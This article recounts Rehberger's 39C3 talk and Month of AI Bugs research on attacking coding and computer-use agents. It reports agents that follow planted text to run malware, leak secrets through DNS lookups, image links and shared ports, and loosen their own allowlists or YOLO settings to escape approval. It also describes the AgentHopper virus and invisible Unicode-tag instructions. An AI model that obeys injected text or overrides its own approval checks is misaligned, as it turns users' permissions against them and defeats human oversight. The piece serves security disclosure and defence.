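# Johann Rehberger's 39C3 talk "Agentic ProbLLMs": attacks on AI coding and computer-use agents

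## The talk and the attack pattern behind it

Johann Rehberger gave the security talk "Agentic ProbLLMs: Exploiting AI Computer-Use and Coding Agents" on 28 December 2025 in Hamburg, at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress (39C3), the yearly conference of the hacker association Chaos Computer Club. AI agents are language models connected to tools, so they can run commands, edit files or browse the web. The talk covered coding agents, which read, write and run software on the developer's own machine or in the vendor's cloud, and computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Rehberger showed that an outsider who can put text where such an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a bug report, can often get the agent to act for the outsider instead of its user.

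### Rehberger and the Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger is a red teamer, someone who attacks an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before an intruder does. The Chaos Computer Club's *Speaker Profile* credits him with over twenty years in the field. He set up a red team in Microsoft's Azure Data division, built another at Uber and now directs the one at the games company Electronic Arts. He has written a book on red teaming and contributed to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack techniques. He publishes his AI work on his blog, Embrace The Red, and goes by the handle wunderwuzzi.

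Rehberger spoke at 13:30 on the second day of the congress. The recording, the Chaos Computer Club's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), runs just under 59 minutes and had about 66,000 views by June 2026.

Most of the material goes back to August 2025, when Rehberger published a security flaw in an AI product nearly every day under the heading "Month of AI Bugs". Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. They cover:

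- coding agents and editors that developers install: Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro;
- agents that mostly work from the cloud: ChatGPT Codex, Google Jules, Devin AI, OpenHands and Manus;
- ChatGPT itself, "deep research" agents as a class, and an Anthropic MCP server, which is an add-on program that gives an agent further tools (here, access to files) through the Model Context Protocol.

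There were four posts on Windsurf and three each on Devin, Jules, Amp and Amazon Q. The last post presented AgentHopper, an experimental virus that combines several of the flaws.

The project's home page, Embrace the Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), gives its aim as raising awareness of these attacks and of "the dangers of over-reliance on LLM output" (an LLM is a large language model). The project also aims to publicise cases where vendors do not respond, to push them to act. Halfway through the month, the software developer Simon Willison, who has written about such attacks since 2022, reviewed the posts so far. In *The Summer of Johann* (2025), he found "an alarming number of cases" in which the vendor had let a deadline of 90 or 120 days pass without a fix.

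Rehberger gave the talk for the sixth and final time in Hamburg. He had presented earlier versions in Taiwan and Bangkok in August, in Portugal in September, and in San Francisco and on Vancouver Island in October, according to the record of the accompanying paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), posted to the research archive Zenodo on 25 February 2026. The content changed between versions. Rehberger (2026) recounts in *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* that the first demonstration in Portugal was an attack on ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browser-driving agent. The Hamburg abstract still names Operator, but the Hamburg slides have no section on it. They include one on Google's Antigravity, which the August posts do not cover.

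The slides for Rehberger (2025), *Agentic ProbLLMs*, continue after the "Thanks!" slide with a four-minute part on ChatGPT's memory, in which an attacker plants instructions that persist across conversations. Rehberger may well have left this part out on stage. He planned about 45 minutes for the rest of the talk, which left time in the hour for this part, but also for audience questions. heise online's press report, *39C3*, describes the demonstrations in some detail but does not mention ChatGPT's memory.

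### How an agent works, and why it takes text for orders

On his slides, Rehberger divides an agent's work into four stages (perceive, reason, decide, act) and compares them to the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that fighter pilots learn. In software, the loop runs between a language model, which only produces text, and an ordinary program. The program sends the model the user's request, the vendor's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes an answer.

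The weakness lies in that growing text. It contains the user's request, and it also contains whatever the tools have fetched: web pages, source code, strangers' comments. If somebody has hidden instructions in the fetched material and the agent follows them as though its user had given them, that is an indirect prompt injection. (In the direct kind, the attacker types to the model.)

SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. A visitor to a website types database commands into a form field, and the database executes them. Developers prevent this by sending the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes the input. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such fix is in sight for language models. He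 published the piece three weeks before the talk. He explains that a model doesn't receive commands and data separately; it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection could. His view agrees closely with Rehberger's, but the two are not fully independent, since he thanks Rehberger for discussions on the piece.

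Vendors try to draw the missing line by wrapping each stretch of text in a label that marks it as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, and by training the model to give text from tools no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied what happens to these labels inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different labels and trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave it cases where label and style disagreed. When text was written like a user's message but labelled as tool output, the classifier's reading of one model's internal activity matched the style rather than the label, at 87.6 percent "user" and 9.3 percent "tool".

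In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the same measure, from 2 percent where the classifier detected the least confusion to 70 percent where it detected the most. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot run it on the closed commercial models behind most of the products in the talk. Still, the results give a mechanism for what Rehberger kept finding in practice.

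Not every injection works, and training has made the newest models much harder to fool. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to get a secret out of one man's AI assistant, and all of them failed. Willison was impressed but still advised against using such a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a better attacker might still succeed.

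### The AI Kill Chain

"Kill chain" is a military term that security specialists borrowed for the series of steps an attacker has to complete. The concept appeals to defenders because breaking any one step stops the attack. In Embrace the Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Rehberger describes an AI Kill Chain with three steps: prompt injection, confused deputy and automatic tool invocation. Willison says the idea was inspired by his own "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside that makes an agent liable to leak. The trifecta is about data exfiltration, meaning private data reaching someone who should not have it, while Rehberger's chain applies to any action an agent can take.

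A harmless example starts when a developer asks a coding agent to summarise a file of release notes that came with someone else's software.

1. **Prompt injection.** The agent opens the file, and its contents join the text in front of the model. Among the notes, their author has placed a sentence addressed to AI assistants, telling them to create an empty folder named "lemon" as well. The model's next output is a request to create that folder.
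2. **Confused deputy.** The author of the notes has no account on the developer's machine and could not create anything there. The agent can, because it runs with the developer's permissions. It is now a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own legitimate permissions for someone else. The attacker has stolen no password and broken no lock, and as far as the operating system can tell, the request is the developer's own.
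3. **Automatic tool invocation.** The program around the model checks whether this action needs the developer's approval. Creating folders does not, so it creates the folder. The model goes on to write a perfectly good summary, and the developer may never notice "lemon".

The chain is the same if the folder is replaced with a command that sends off a password. If the attacker can choose the command, the attack becomes remote code execution, which means an outsider can run whatever they like on someone else's machine.

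Defences differ in which of these steps they target. Training the model, marking outside text as data and filtering out suspicious phrases all target the injection, making the model less likely to ask for the folder. David C is especially wary of phrase filters because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that has only memorised known attacks in training will refuse those but miss new ones, whereas a model that recognised the file as a file would ignore any order in it, however phrased. They think current defences rely mostly on memorisation.

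Cutting the agent's permissions addresses the confused deputy problem. David C cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent could still summarise the release notes, but it would lose the folder tool as soon as it opened them. The rule would limit coding agents, whose users want them to read other people's code and then change files. A milder measure is to run the agent in an isolated environment with no passwords, where an unwanted folder or a more serious action would do little harm.

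A human in the loop, meaning a person who must confirm an action before the agent takes it, can stop the attack at the last step. The developer would see a request for a folder that nobody had asked for and could decline it. Willison considers "automatic" the important word in Rehberger's formula because many products rely on such confirmations and several of the August attacks bypassed them. Rehberger advised Cognition, the maker of Devin, to put the approval outside the chat. A confirmation inside the chat depends on the model, which the attacker has already taken over.

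Human approval is also an unreliable safeguard. Willison describes a study Anthropic published in August 2026 in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. One approval prompt in each session was for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it.

Some defences limit what an attack can achieve without blocking any of its three steps. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. This kind of restriction would stop the password from leaving but would not prevent "lemon", because injections can still reach the model and distort its answers. Ordinary code enforces the restriction, so it holds even when an injection has manipulated the model, which training cannot guarantee.

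Rehberger also points out that the chain can start without an attacker's text. A model might take a harmful action because of a backdoor or some other latent behaviour from its training. Filters on incoming text wouldn't help in that case, but limits on permissions and actions still would.

Other researchers have since described a longer attack chain. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that prompt injections have grown into a kind of multi-step malware. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) lists seven steps: initial access through prompt injection, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and the attacker's final action. Rehberger's pattern describes how one planted sentence leads to one action, which may take seconds, while the longer chain covers a whole intrusion, in which that may happen many times. The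 advice that accompanies the longer chain, to assume that the injection will succeed and build defences against the later steps, is close to Rehberger's own.

### Demonstrations, not success rates

In Hamburg, Rehberger presented working attacks on named products, most of which went all the way from planted text to stolen data or a running program. This is strong evidence of a security flaw, because one success proves that the attack is possible and a vendor can repeat the steps to check it. Security researchers don't normally ask how often such an attack succeeds.

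It makes sense to ask how often an attack on a language model works, because the same text may work on one try and fail on the next. The talk gives little more than rough descriptions. According to the slides, attack texts "often just work across agents", and a single-page attack on Devin is "often refused", while one spread over two pages works "consistently". Rehberger doesn't give the number of tries. The August posts also list only successful attacks, so they can't be used to work out what share of attempts failed or what share of products resisted.

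*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 percent. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. These rates could overstate the risk from real attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation, which a real outsider usually cannot. They could also understate it, because an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met the organisers' criteria for concealing it, and many real attacks would do their damage without concealment.

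The competition compared models, whereas many of Rehberger's findings concern the program around the model, such as which commands it runs without asking and which files it lets the agent change. A model that resists 99.5 percent of injections is still a poor safeguard if the product carries out the instructions in the other 0.5 percent without asking the user. If each injection had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who planted 200 would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

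## How agents were led to run malware and leak secrets

### Claude Computer Use: a download link on a web page

The oldest attack in the talk dates from October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Computer Use as a beta. The agent views the screen through screenshots and can also run typed commands. Rehberger wanted to know whether a web page could give him control of the agent's computer. He set up a command-and control server, which intruders use to send orders to computers they have broken into. He then made a small program that connects to that server and waits for orders, and offered it for download on a web page as a "support tool".

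Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* recounts that in the first attempts, the page directed Claude to fetch the file with a typed command. Claude refused, objecting to the untrusted address. A simpler page, which had Claude download the file through the browser, worked. Claude clicked the link but could not find the file in the download folder, so it searched the disk. It then changed the file's permissions so it could run, and started it. Seconds later, Rehberger recalls, the computer connected to his server and he could run commands on it. He coined the word "ZombAI" for a computer taken over this way.

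The page gave Claude only the goal, and Claude found the missing file and changed the permissions on its own. The persistence that makes an agent useful therefore also helped the attacker. Claude could launch an unknown program without anyone's approval, and nothing limited which machines the computer could connect to. The only obstacle was Claude's own caution, which applied to a typed download but not to a mouse click.

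The user made the test easier by sending Claude straight to the malicious page. In August 2025 Rehberger also tried the page on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. According to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, he changed only the program behind the link, and OpenHands downloaded and ran it.

### AI ClickFix: a trick for people, adapted to agents

ClickFix is a trick that criminals and state-backed hackers play on people. Rehberger lists five groups that use it, including APT28, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The attackers typically break into a website that people trust and add a dialog that asks visitors to prove they are human. When a visitor clicks the button, a script on the page copies a command to the clipboard. The dialog then shows instructions to open a window for typing commands, paste the clipboard's contents and press Enter.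 Visitors who follow these steps run the attacker's command on their own computer, believing they have passed a routine check.

Rehberger built several versions of the attack for computer-use agents and showed it at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* describes one that he tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model. He added a picture of the terminal icon to the instructions so that Claude could find the icon on its screen. Claude clicked the button, opened the terminal, pasted in a command and pressed Enter. The command fetched a script from Rehberger's server and ran it.

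Claude sometimes refused. Rehberger suspects it mistook the page for a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, which it is trained to leave to the user. After he reworded parts of the page, it almost never refused.

In this version, the script on the page put the harmful command on the clipboard, and Claude only clicked and pressed keys. Because Claude never wrote the command, a safeguard that examined the commands a model writes would have missed it. The safeguard has to be on the computer itself, where it can examine what is about to run or limit the damage. Rehberger recommends isolating the machine, restricting its network connections and installing software that monitors for intrusions. He adds that even an isolated machine may hold access keys or source code worth stealing.

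### Devin: five channels for a secret

Cognition's Devin runs on its own machine in the cloud. Users can give it a task through Slack and leave it unsupervised. Rehberger paid $500 for 30 days of access and tested it in April 2025.

His first scenario, in Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, started with a GitHub issue, a bug report or request posted alongside a project's code. The user asked Devin to investigate the issue. Its text mentioned a support tool that might help, so Devin followed the link to Rehberger's site, downloaded the tool and tried to run it. When the operating system denied permission, Devin opened another terminal, granted the permission itself and ran the program, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine.

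This test was more realistic than the one with Claude Computer Use because the user never named the malicious site. Rehberger found that agents readily click links and that attacks often work on the first try once an agent has reached a site he controls. Devin tended to cancel the program soon after starting it, but copying secrets takes only milliseconds, so Rehberger set up his server to send its first commands as soon as a connection opened.

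Users can store passwords and access keys in Devin, which makes them available on its machine as environment variables, named values that programs there can read. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* and the slides together describe five channels through which these could reach an attacker:

| Channel | How the secret leaves | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
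| Command line | Devin sends it in a web request | Worked, after Devin had corrected several errors in the request |
| Browser | Devin opens an address with the secret attached, or pastes the secret into a web page | Worked both ways; Devin wrote a short program to encode the data |
| Image in the chat | Devin writes an image link that contains the secret, and the chat window requests the image from the attacker's server | Worked |
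| Link in Slack | Devin posts a link with the secret in invisible characters | No automatic leak, but the secret left when Rehberger clicked the link |
| Port sharing | Devin publishes its files at a public web address | Worked, with instructions spread over two pages |

Slack normally fetches a preview of a posted link, which would have sent out the secret in Devin's link without a click. Cognition had apparently turned previews off for Devin's messages, so the leak required someone to click the link.

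Port sharing exposed the most data. A port is a numbered connection point through which a program exchanges data with other machines. Devin has a tool that makes any port on its machine reachable from the internet and returns a public address, so users can try out a website Devin is building. Following instructions on Rehberger's first web page, Devin started a simple web server offering the contents of its home folder, then opened a second page. Following the instructions there, it shared the server's port and put the resulting address into an image link in the chat. When the chat window requested the image, the address reached Rehberger. He could then open it in a browser and choose which files to read, whereas the other channels send out only what the agent has picked.

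The tool's definition, which Embrace the Red reproduces, included a caution that Devin should make sure shared apps do not access "any local backends", meaning services on the same machine. But this caution is only an instruction to the model, and the attack works by giving the model other instructions. No person had to approve the sharing, and Rehberger found no firewall rule limiting who could open the address. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how he later found a similar tool in Manus, a general-purpose agent, and used it to reach the code editor on that agent's machine.

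Closing one of Devin's channels would have left the others open. Devin's machine had unrestricted internet access by default, and Rehberger advised Cognition to reverse that default. That alone would not have stopped the leak through images, because the user's chat window, not Devin's machine, requests the image. He therefore also recommended that the chat not display images or links from untrusted sites.

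### Claude Code: a secret inside a domain name

Rehberger contrasts products like Devin, which start with access to nearly everything, with those that start with a few functions and ask before doing more. His example of the more careful approach is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the developer's own machine. It reads a project's files without asking but normally needs the developer's approval to run a command. For instance, it asks before using `curl`, which fetches data from the web.

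While using Claude Code, Rehberger noticed that it ran `whoami`, a command that prints the current user's name, without asking for approval. He searched Claude Code's program file for that word and found the allowlist, which contains the commands that the agent may run without asking. Allowlists are useful because developers who have to approve every trivial command soon stop reading the prompts. But every command on the list has to be harmless even when an attacker chooses how to use it.

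Rehberger gave the list to Claude and asked whether any of the commands offered a way around the approval check. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that Claude picked out four that could leak data: `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`. The last three look up information about domain names. `ping` tests whether another computer responds, but if given a name, it must first look up the numerical address.

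These lookups go through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Suppose that a project's settings file contains the password `tulip4471` and that an attacker owns the domain `attacker.example`. The leak then works as follows:

1. The developer asks Claude Code to explain a source file. A comment in the file contains planted instructions, which the agent follows.
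2. Claude Code reads the password from the settings file and requests a lookup of `tulip4471.attacker.example`. The lookup command is on the allowlist, so no prompt appears.
3. The developer's computer does not know this name. It asks a resolver, a server that an internet provider or employer typically runs to answer such questions.
4. The resolver does not know the name either, so it finds out which name server is responsible for names ending in `attacker.example`. The owner of a domain decides this, and the attacker has chosen a machine of their own. The resolver sends that machine the full name.
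5. The attacker's name server records the question, which includes `tulip4471`.

Even if the name server replies that no such name exists, it has already received the password. The developer's computer has contacted only its usual resolver, so a firewall that blocks unknown websites but allows ordinary lookups would not stop the leak. The method is slow for large files because each part of a domain name between two dots can hold at most 63 characters, but many passwords and access keys fit into one or two lookups.

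Rehberger leaked an access key from a settings file in this way and also accessed environment variables. Claude refused his first, direct requests, so he had to make their purpose less obvious. It also sometimes declined to send data to addresses that security testers commonly use, but Rehberger found that a domain with no link to testing "always worked". A tester who tried only the common addresses could have overestimated how safe Claude Code was.

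### Amazon Q Developer: when "read-only" commands do harm

Amazon Q Developer had a similar weakness. Rehberger tested its extension for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. The extension, which had over a million downloads, sorted commands into categories such as "readonly", "mutate" and "destructive", and ran read-only commands without asking. It classed `ping` as read-only, so the DNS leak worked here too.

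AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, acknowledges that `ping` and `dig` ran without confirmation. It says the lookups could leak "metadata", whereas the title of Rehberger's post on the flaw refers to secrets. His word is more accurate, because a looked-up name can carry any short text the agent can read.

Amazon's categories were based on the damage a command could do to the developer's machine and didn't cover the data it could send out. The label for `ping` was accurate in a sense, since the command changes nothing on the machine, but an attacker can steal a password without changing anything.

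The `find` command, which searches for files, was more dangerous still. Amazon Q also classed it as read-only, but as Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* explains, `find` has options for starting another program when it finds a file. The extension checked the command's name but not its options, so an attacker could use `find` to start any program without the developer's approval. In the demonstration, the developer asks Amazon Q to explain a source file with planted instructions in a comment, and the calculator opens. Security researchers often use the calculator as harmless proof that they could have started any program.

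Rehberger then had Amazon Q download a program that connected the machine to his command-and-control server. This took longer because the extension used Anthropic's Claude 4, which frequently refused to fetch files from a remote server and recognised simple attempts to disguise the command. He kept trying until one version worked reliably. The model's refusals delayed him, but an approval prompt for `find` would have let the developer stop even the calculator from opening.

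AWS notes that the attack requires an open chat session and "intentional access to a malicious file". Neither condition gives much protection, because developers routinely download other people's projects and ask an agent to explain them without knowing that a file is malicious.

Rehberger later reused the `find` flaw in his experimental virus, AgentHopper. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a related problem in Amazon Q, where commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically once the developer had opened the project and chosen to trust it.

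### Jules and Antigravity: instructions that people cannot see

Unicode Tag characters can hide planted instructions from a developer who reads a bug report before handing it to an agent. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes tag characters that mirror the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks but are normally invisible on screen. A language model still receives their numbers, and some models can work out the letters they stand for.

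Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a hidden-text attack on Jules, Google's cloud-based coding agent. A GitHub issue contained a visible request for a comment in the program's main function, along with hidden instructions to add another function, compile the program and run it. Jules drew up a plan that included the hidden instructions, approved it automatically and carried it out. The added function only printed a message, but an attacker could have requested a backdoor, a concealed way into the software.

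Users can also assign an issue to Jules by adding the label "jules" to it on GitHub. Jules then copies the issue's text, including the hidden characters, which are also invisible in the Jules window. A user could have seen the extra function by expanding the steps of the plan. Jules did not remove the hidden characters from the incoming text or wait for a person to approve the plan.

Rehberger first reported the underlying weakness to Google in February 2024. Models were less capable then, and he found that Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, followed instructions written in invisible tag characters far more often. "Gemini 2.5 was really good at interpreting these hidden characters," he said in Hamburg, according to heise online, "and Gemini 3 is exceptional." He attributes this to Google never having filtered the characters out while its models kept improving. Reading tag characters is a kind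 of decoding, so a model that gets better at decoding in general also gets better at reading them. The comparison is a tester's judgement, not a measured success rate, but it is still an exception to the trend of newer models being harder to fool.

Claude is affected as well as Gemini. Amazon Q passed tag characters on to Claude, and Rehberger combined them with the `find` flaw to run programs from invisible instructions. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Claude followed hidden text less reliably than visible text and sometimes refused. The post adds that, to Rehberger's knowledge, only OpenAI had dealt with the characters before they could influence its models. Developers who use other vendors' models have to do so themselves. A filter is easy to build and would block little legitimate text, because tag characters have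 almost no everyday use apart from a few flag emoji.

Google launched Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, in November 2025. It is based on code from Windsurf, an editor in which Rehberger had found several flaws in May 2025. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published a week after the launch, shows that Antigravity still had some of them. For example, the agent could read a project's secrets and send them out through its tool for opening web pages without asking the developer.

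By default, Antigravity also let the model decide which commands were safe enough to run without approval, which Rehberger compares to rolling dice. An attacker who tricks the model into choosing a command may also trick it into judging that command safe.

This setting made the flaw harder to demonstrate, because a model can correctly judge that opening the calculator is safe. Rehberger instead had the agent download a script from a remote server and run it, which the model ought to stop. Many models refuse such a request, but he found versions that worked with both models he tried in Antigravity, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He also got Antigravity to download and run malware by giving it instructions in tag characters. He found the agent more resistant, but not immune, when the model planned or reasoned at length before acting.

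Antigravity had no approval step for tools from MCP servers. In one demonstration, Rehberger put invisible instructions into a ticket in Linear, a task-tracking service. When the developer had Antigravity fetch the ticket through an MCP server, the instructions reached the model and led to the takeover of the developer's computer. An attacker would have needed only a way to get text into a ticket, not access to the project's code. Rehberger mentions that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, shows developers what an MCP tool has returned and lets them decide whether to pass it to the model. This review would help against the Linear ticket only if the display made the tag characters visible.

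## Agents that rewrote their own settings, and the AgentHopper virus

Rehberger also found several agents that could give themselves new permissions. Coding agents have to edit files, so some products let them write anywhere in the project folder without asking the developer. Editors often keep settings in the same folder so that a team can share them with the code, and for some agents these settings include the allowlist. An attacker who controls such an agent can have it loosen its settings without approval and then run any command without a prompt, so a human in the loop gives no protection.

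### GitHub Copilot: one line in a settings file

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* begins with Rehberger noticing that Copilot in Visual Studio Code created and changed project files without asking. It wrote the changes straight to disk, whereas many other editors first show the developer the old and new text to accept or reject. He looked for features that depend on settings in the project folder and quickly found one that automatically approves all of the agent's actions, known as YOLO mode ("you only live once"). The feature was experimental, but ordinary installations on Windows, macOS and Linux all included it.

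The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker plants instructions in a source file, a web page, a GitHub issue or the output of a tool. In the demonstration, they are in a comment in a source file, and the developer asks Copilot about that file.
2. Copilot follows the instructions and adds one line to the project's settings file, creating the file if it does not exist.
3. The new setting takes effect at once and puts Copilot into YOLO mode.
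4. Copilot runs the attacker's command. The planted text can include different commands for different operating systems.

The calculator opened, as in the Amazon Q demonstration. Rehberger then had Copilot download malware that connected the computer to his command-and-control server. He also got the attack to work with instructions written in invisible characters, but less reliably. Models often refused to follow them, and Visual Studio Code typically warns the developer about such characters.

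The flaw is CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 ("high"). The score takes into account that the user has to do something for the attack to work, but with Copilot this could be as little as asking about a file. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the catalogue record, includes an August 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the technical impact as "total" but knew of no exploitation and did not consider the attack automatable.

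At least two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, found the flaw independently, and Microsoft told Rehberger it was already tracking the issue. Attackers could probably have found it too.

Protecting the YOLO setting alone would not have been enough. When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger found other files that Copilot could use to run programs, including one that defines tasks for the editor and one that lists MCP servers. Ideally, he would have a person approve every file change, but that would mean many more approval prompts. In his post on Amp Code, he asks only that the developer approve changes to critical files.

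### Amp Code and AWS Kiro: new tools and longer allowlists

Amp Code, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could widen its own permissions in two ways. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how planted text could make the agent add commands to its allowlist or register a new MCP server in its settings. Amp launched the new server immediately, without any further command from the model, so an attacker who could add a server could choose a program to run.

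Rehberger tested AWS Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, on the day of its release in July 2025. Both methods also worked there, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*. A single allowlist entry approved every command, and a malicious MCP server started as soon as Kiro saved its settings file. The developer only had to chat with Kiro about the project, not compile or run it.

Kiro kept both settings files in the project folder. Rehberger advised AWS to move sensitive options to the user's profile, a personal folder outside the project, because most agents can write only within the project. Amp already kept its settings in the user's profile, but it could write outside the project without approval. Moving the settings therefore helps only if the agent cannot write to the new location.

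Rehberger is convinced that agents will eventually exploit such flaws without an attacker. They can read their own documentation, find the setting that blocks a command they need for a task, and change that setting.

### One agent changing another's settings

Some vendors responded by stopping their agents from changing their own settings. But many developers use more than one agent on the same project, and the agents' settings files are often all in the project folder. Willison (2025) describes an attack that Rehberger calls "Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation", with GitHub Copilot and Claude Code as the example. An attacker uses planted text to make one agent, which cannot loosen its own settings, loosen the other's. The second agent, now less restricted, can then loosen the first agent's settings.

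The attack still worked in 2026, even as agents got better at protecting themselves, according to *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan had experimented with it before learning of Rehberger's work. A vendor can easily list its own settings files as off limits, but it would also have to keep track of every competitor's files. Isolating the agents from each other avoids that problem. Willison concluded that he should run coding agents in a locked-down container, an isolated environment on his machine.

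Agents changing their own settings also remained a problem. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* reports "configuration poisoning" and one other kind of flaw in tools from several vendors. Cymulate names Cursor CLI, AWS Kiro, the Codex desktop app, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI as vulnerable, though not all in the same way.

### AgentHopper: a virus that travels in source code

For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, several popular coding agents had flaws that let an attacker run a program by planting text. Rehberger wondered whether a single text could exploit them all and spread from one developer to the next. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* presents the virus he built to find out.

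An infection starts when a developer's agent reads the planted text and follows it. The agent downloads and runs the AgentHopper program, which searches the computer for repositories, the folders where the version-control tool Git keeps a project and its history. AgentHopper inserts the planted text into their source code and uploads the changed projects to GitHub, overwriting the versions on the server if necessary. When a second developer downloads one of these projects and has an agent work with the code, that agent reads the text and the cycle starts again. The second developer's computer may hold projects that the first had no access to, so the virus can reach new teams.

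Rehberger could not know which agent the second developer would use. He therefore gave the text a separate branch for each of four products, and each agent follows the branch meant for it. He had used such conditional instructions before, in emails that made Microsoft's office assistant Copilot act differently depending on who received them. The branches work as follows:

| Agent | Change to its settings | How AgentHopper starts |
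|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Turns on YOLO mode | Copilot downloads and runs it |
| Amp Code | Adds a fake MCP server | The server is a small program that downloads and runs it |
| AWS Kiro | Puts all commands on the allowlist | Kiro downloads and runs it |
| Amazon Q Developer | None | The `find` command, which Amazon Q runs without asking, starts the download |

Rehberger had Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, write AgentHopper and found this "scary simple". AgentHopper automates everything except the developer's own request to the agent, so CISA's judgement that attacks on Copilot could not be automated looks doubtful.

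Rehberger compares AgentHopper to the viruses he remembers from his Commodore Amiga, an early home computer. Those viruses moved from an infected floppy disk into the computer's memory, then copied themselves onto the next disk inserted. People spread them by sharing disks, as developers would spread AgentHopper by sharing code. Unlike an infected disk, which carried the whole virus, an infected repository contains only the planted text. The program comes from a server, so taking that server down would stop new infections.

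A virus needs a person to do something, such as insert a disk or ask an agent about some code, while a worm spreads without any user action. On his slides, Rehberger notes that AgentHopper could become a worm if companies use coding agents in the automated pipelines that test and release software. In such a pipeline, an upload can trigger an agent to review the new code, so nobody needs to ask it. The worm would spread further only if the agent could also upload changes to other repositories, so it would stop at an agent on a temporary machine with access to a single project.

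AgentHopper was only a proof of concept. Rehberger let it spread to demonstration repositories, required his approval before it changed each one, and restricted which addresses could download the program. He gives no figures for how often the text worked on each agent or how many infections in a row succeeded. Vendors had patched all four flaws by the time he published it. The flaws also barely overlapped in time, because Kiro came out on 15 July 2025 and Amazon fixed the flaw in Amazon Q two days later. A real AgentHopper would have depended on developers who were slow to update or who had turned on YOLO mode themselves.

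His more specific advice is meant to stop the upload to GitHub:

- **Branch protection** is a set of rules on GitHub for a branch, or line of development, within a repository. The rules can block uploads that overwrite existing work, or require a second person to review each change.
- **Passphrases on keys** protect the files that developers use to prove their identity to GitHub and to sign their changes. Malware running on a developer's computer can use a key that has no passphrase. If the key has one, the malware also needs the passphrase, unless the developer has already unlocked the key for the session.

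Neither measure protects the first developer's computer, but both make it harder for the virus to reach anyone else's.

### Real and experimental attacks through agents

In July 2025, before Rehberger published AgentHopper, a hacker added a prompt to Amazon Q's extension that told the agent to wipe users' computers and delete their cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it in a public release. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the commands probably wouldn't have worked. The hacker claimed to have got in by simply submitting a change to the extension's public repository, and said the goal was to expose Amazon's "security theater". Unlike AgentHopper, the prompt did not copy itself. It reached users through Amazon's own update, so they could receive it without opening anyone else's code.

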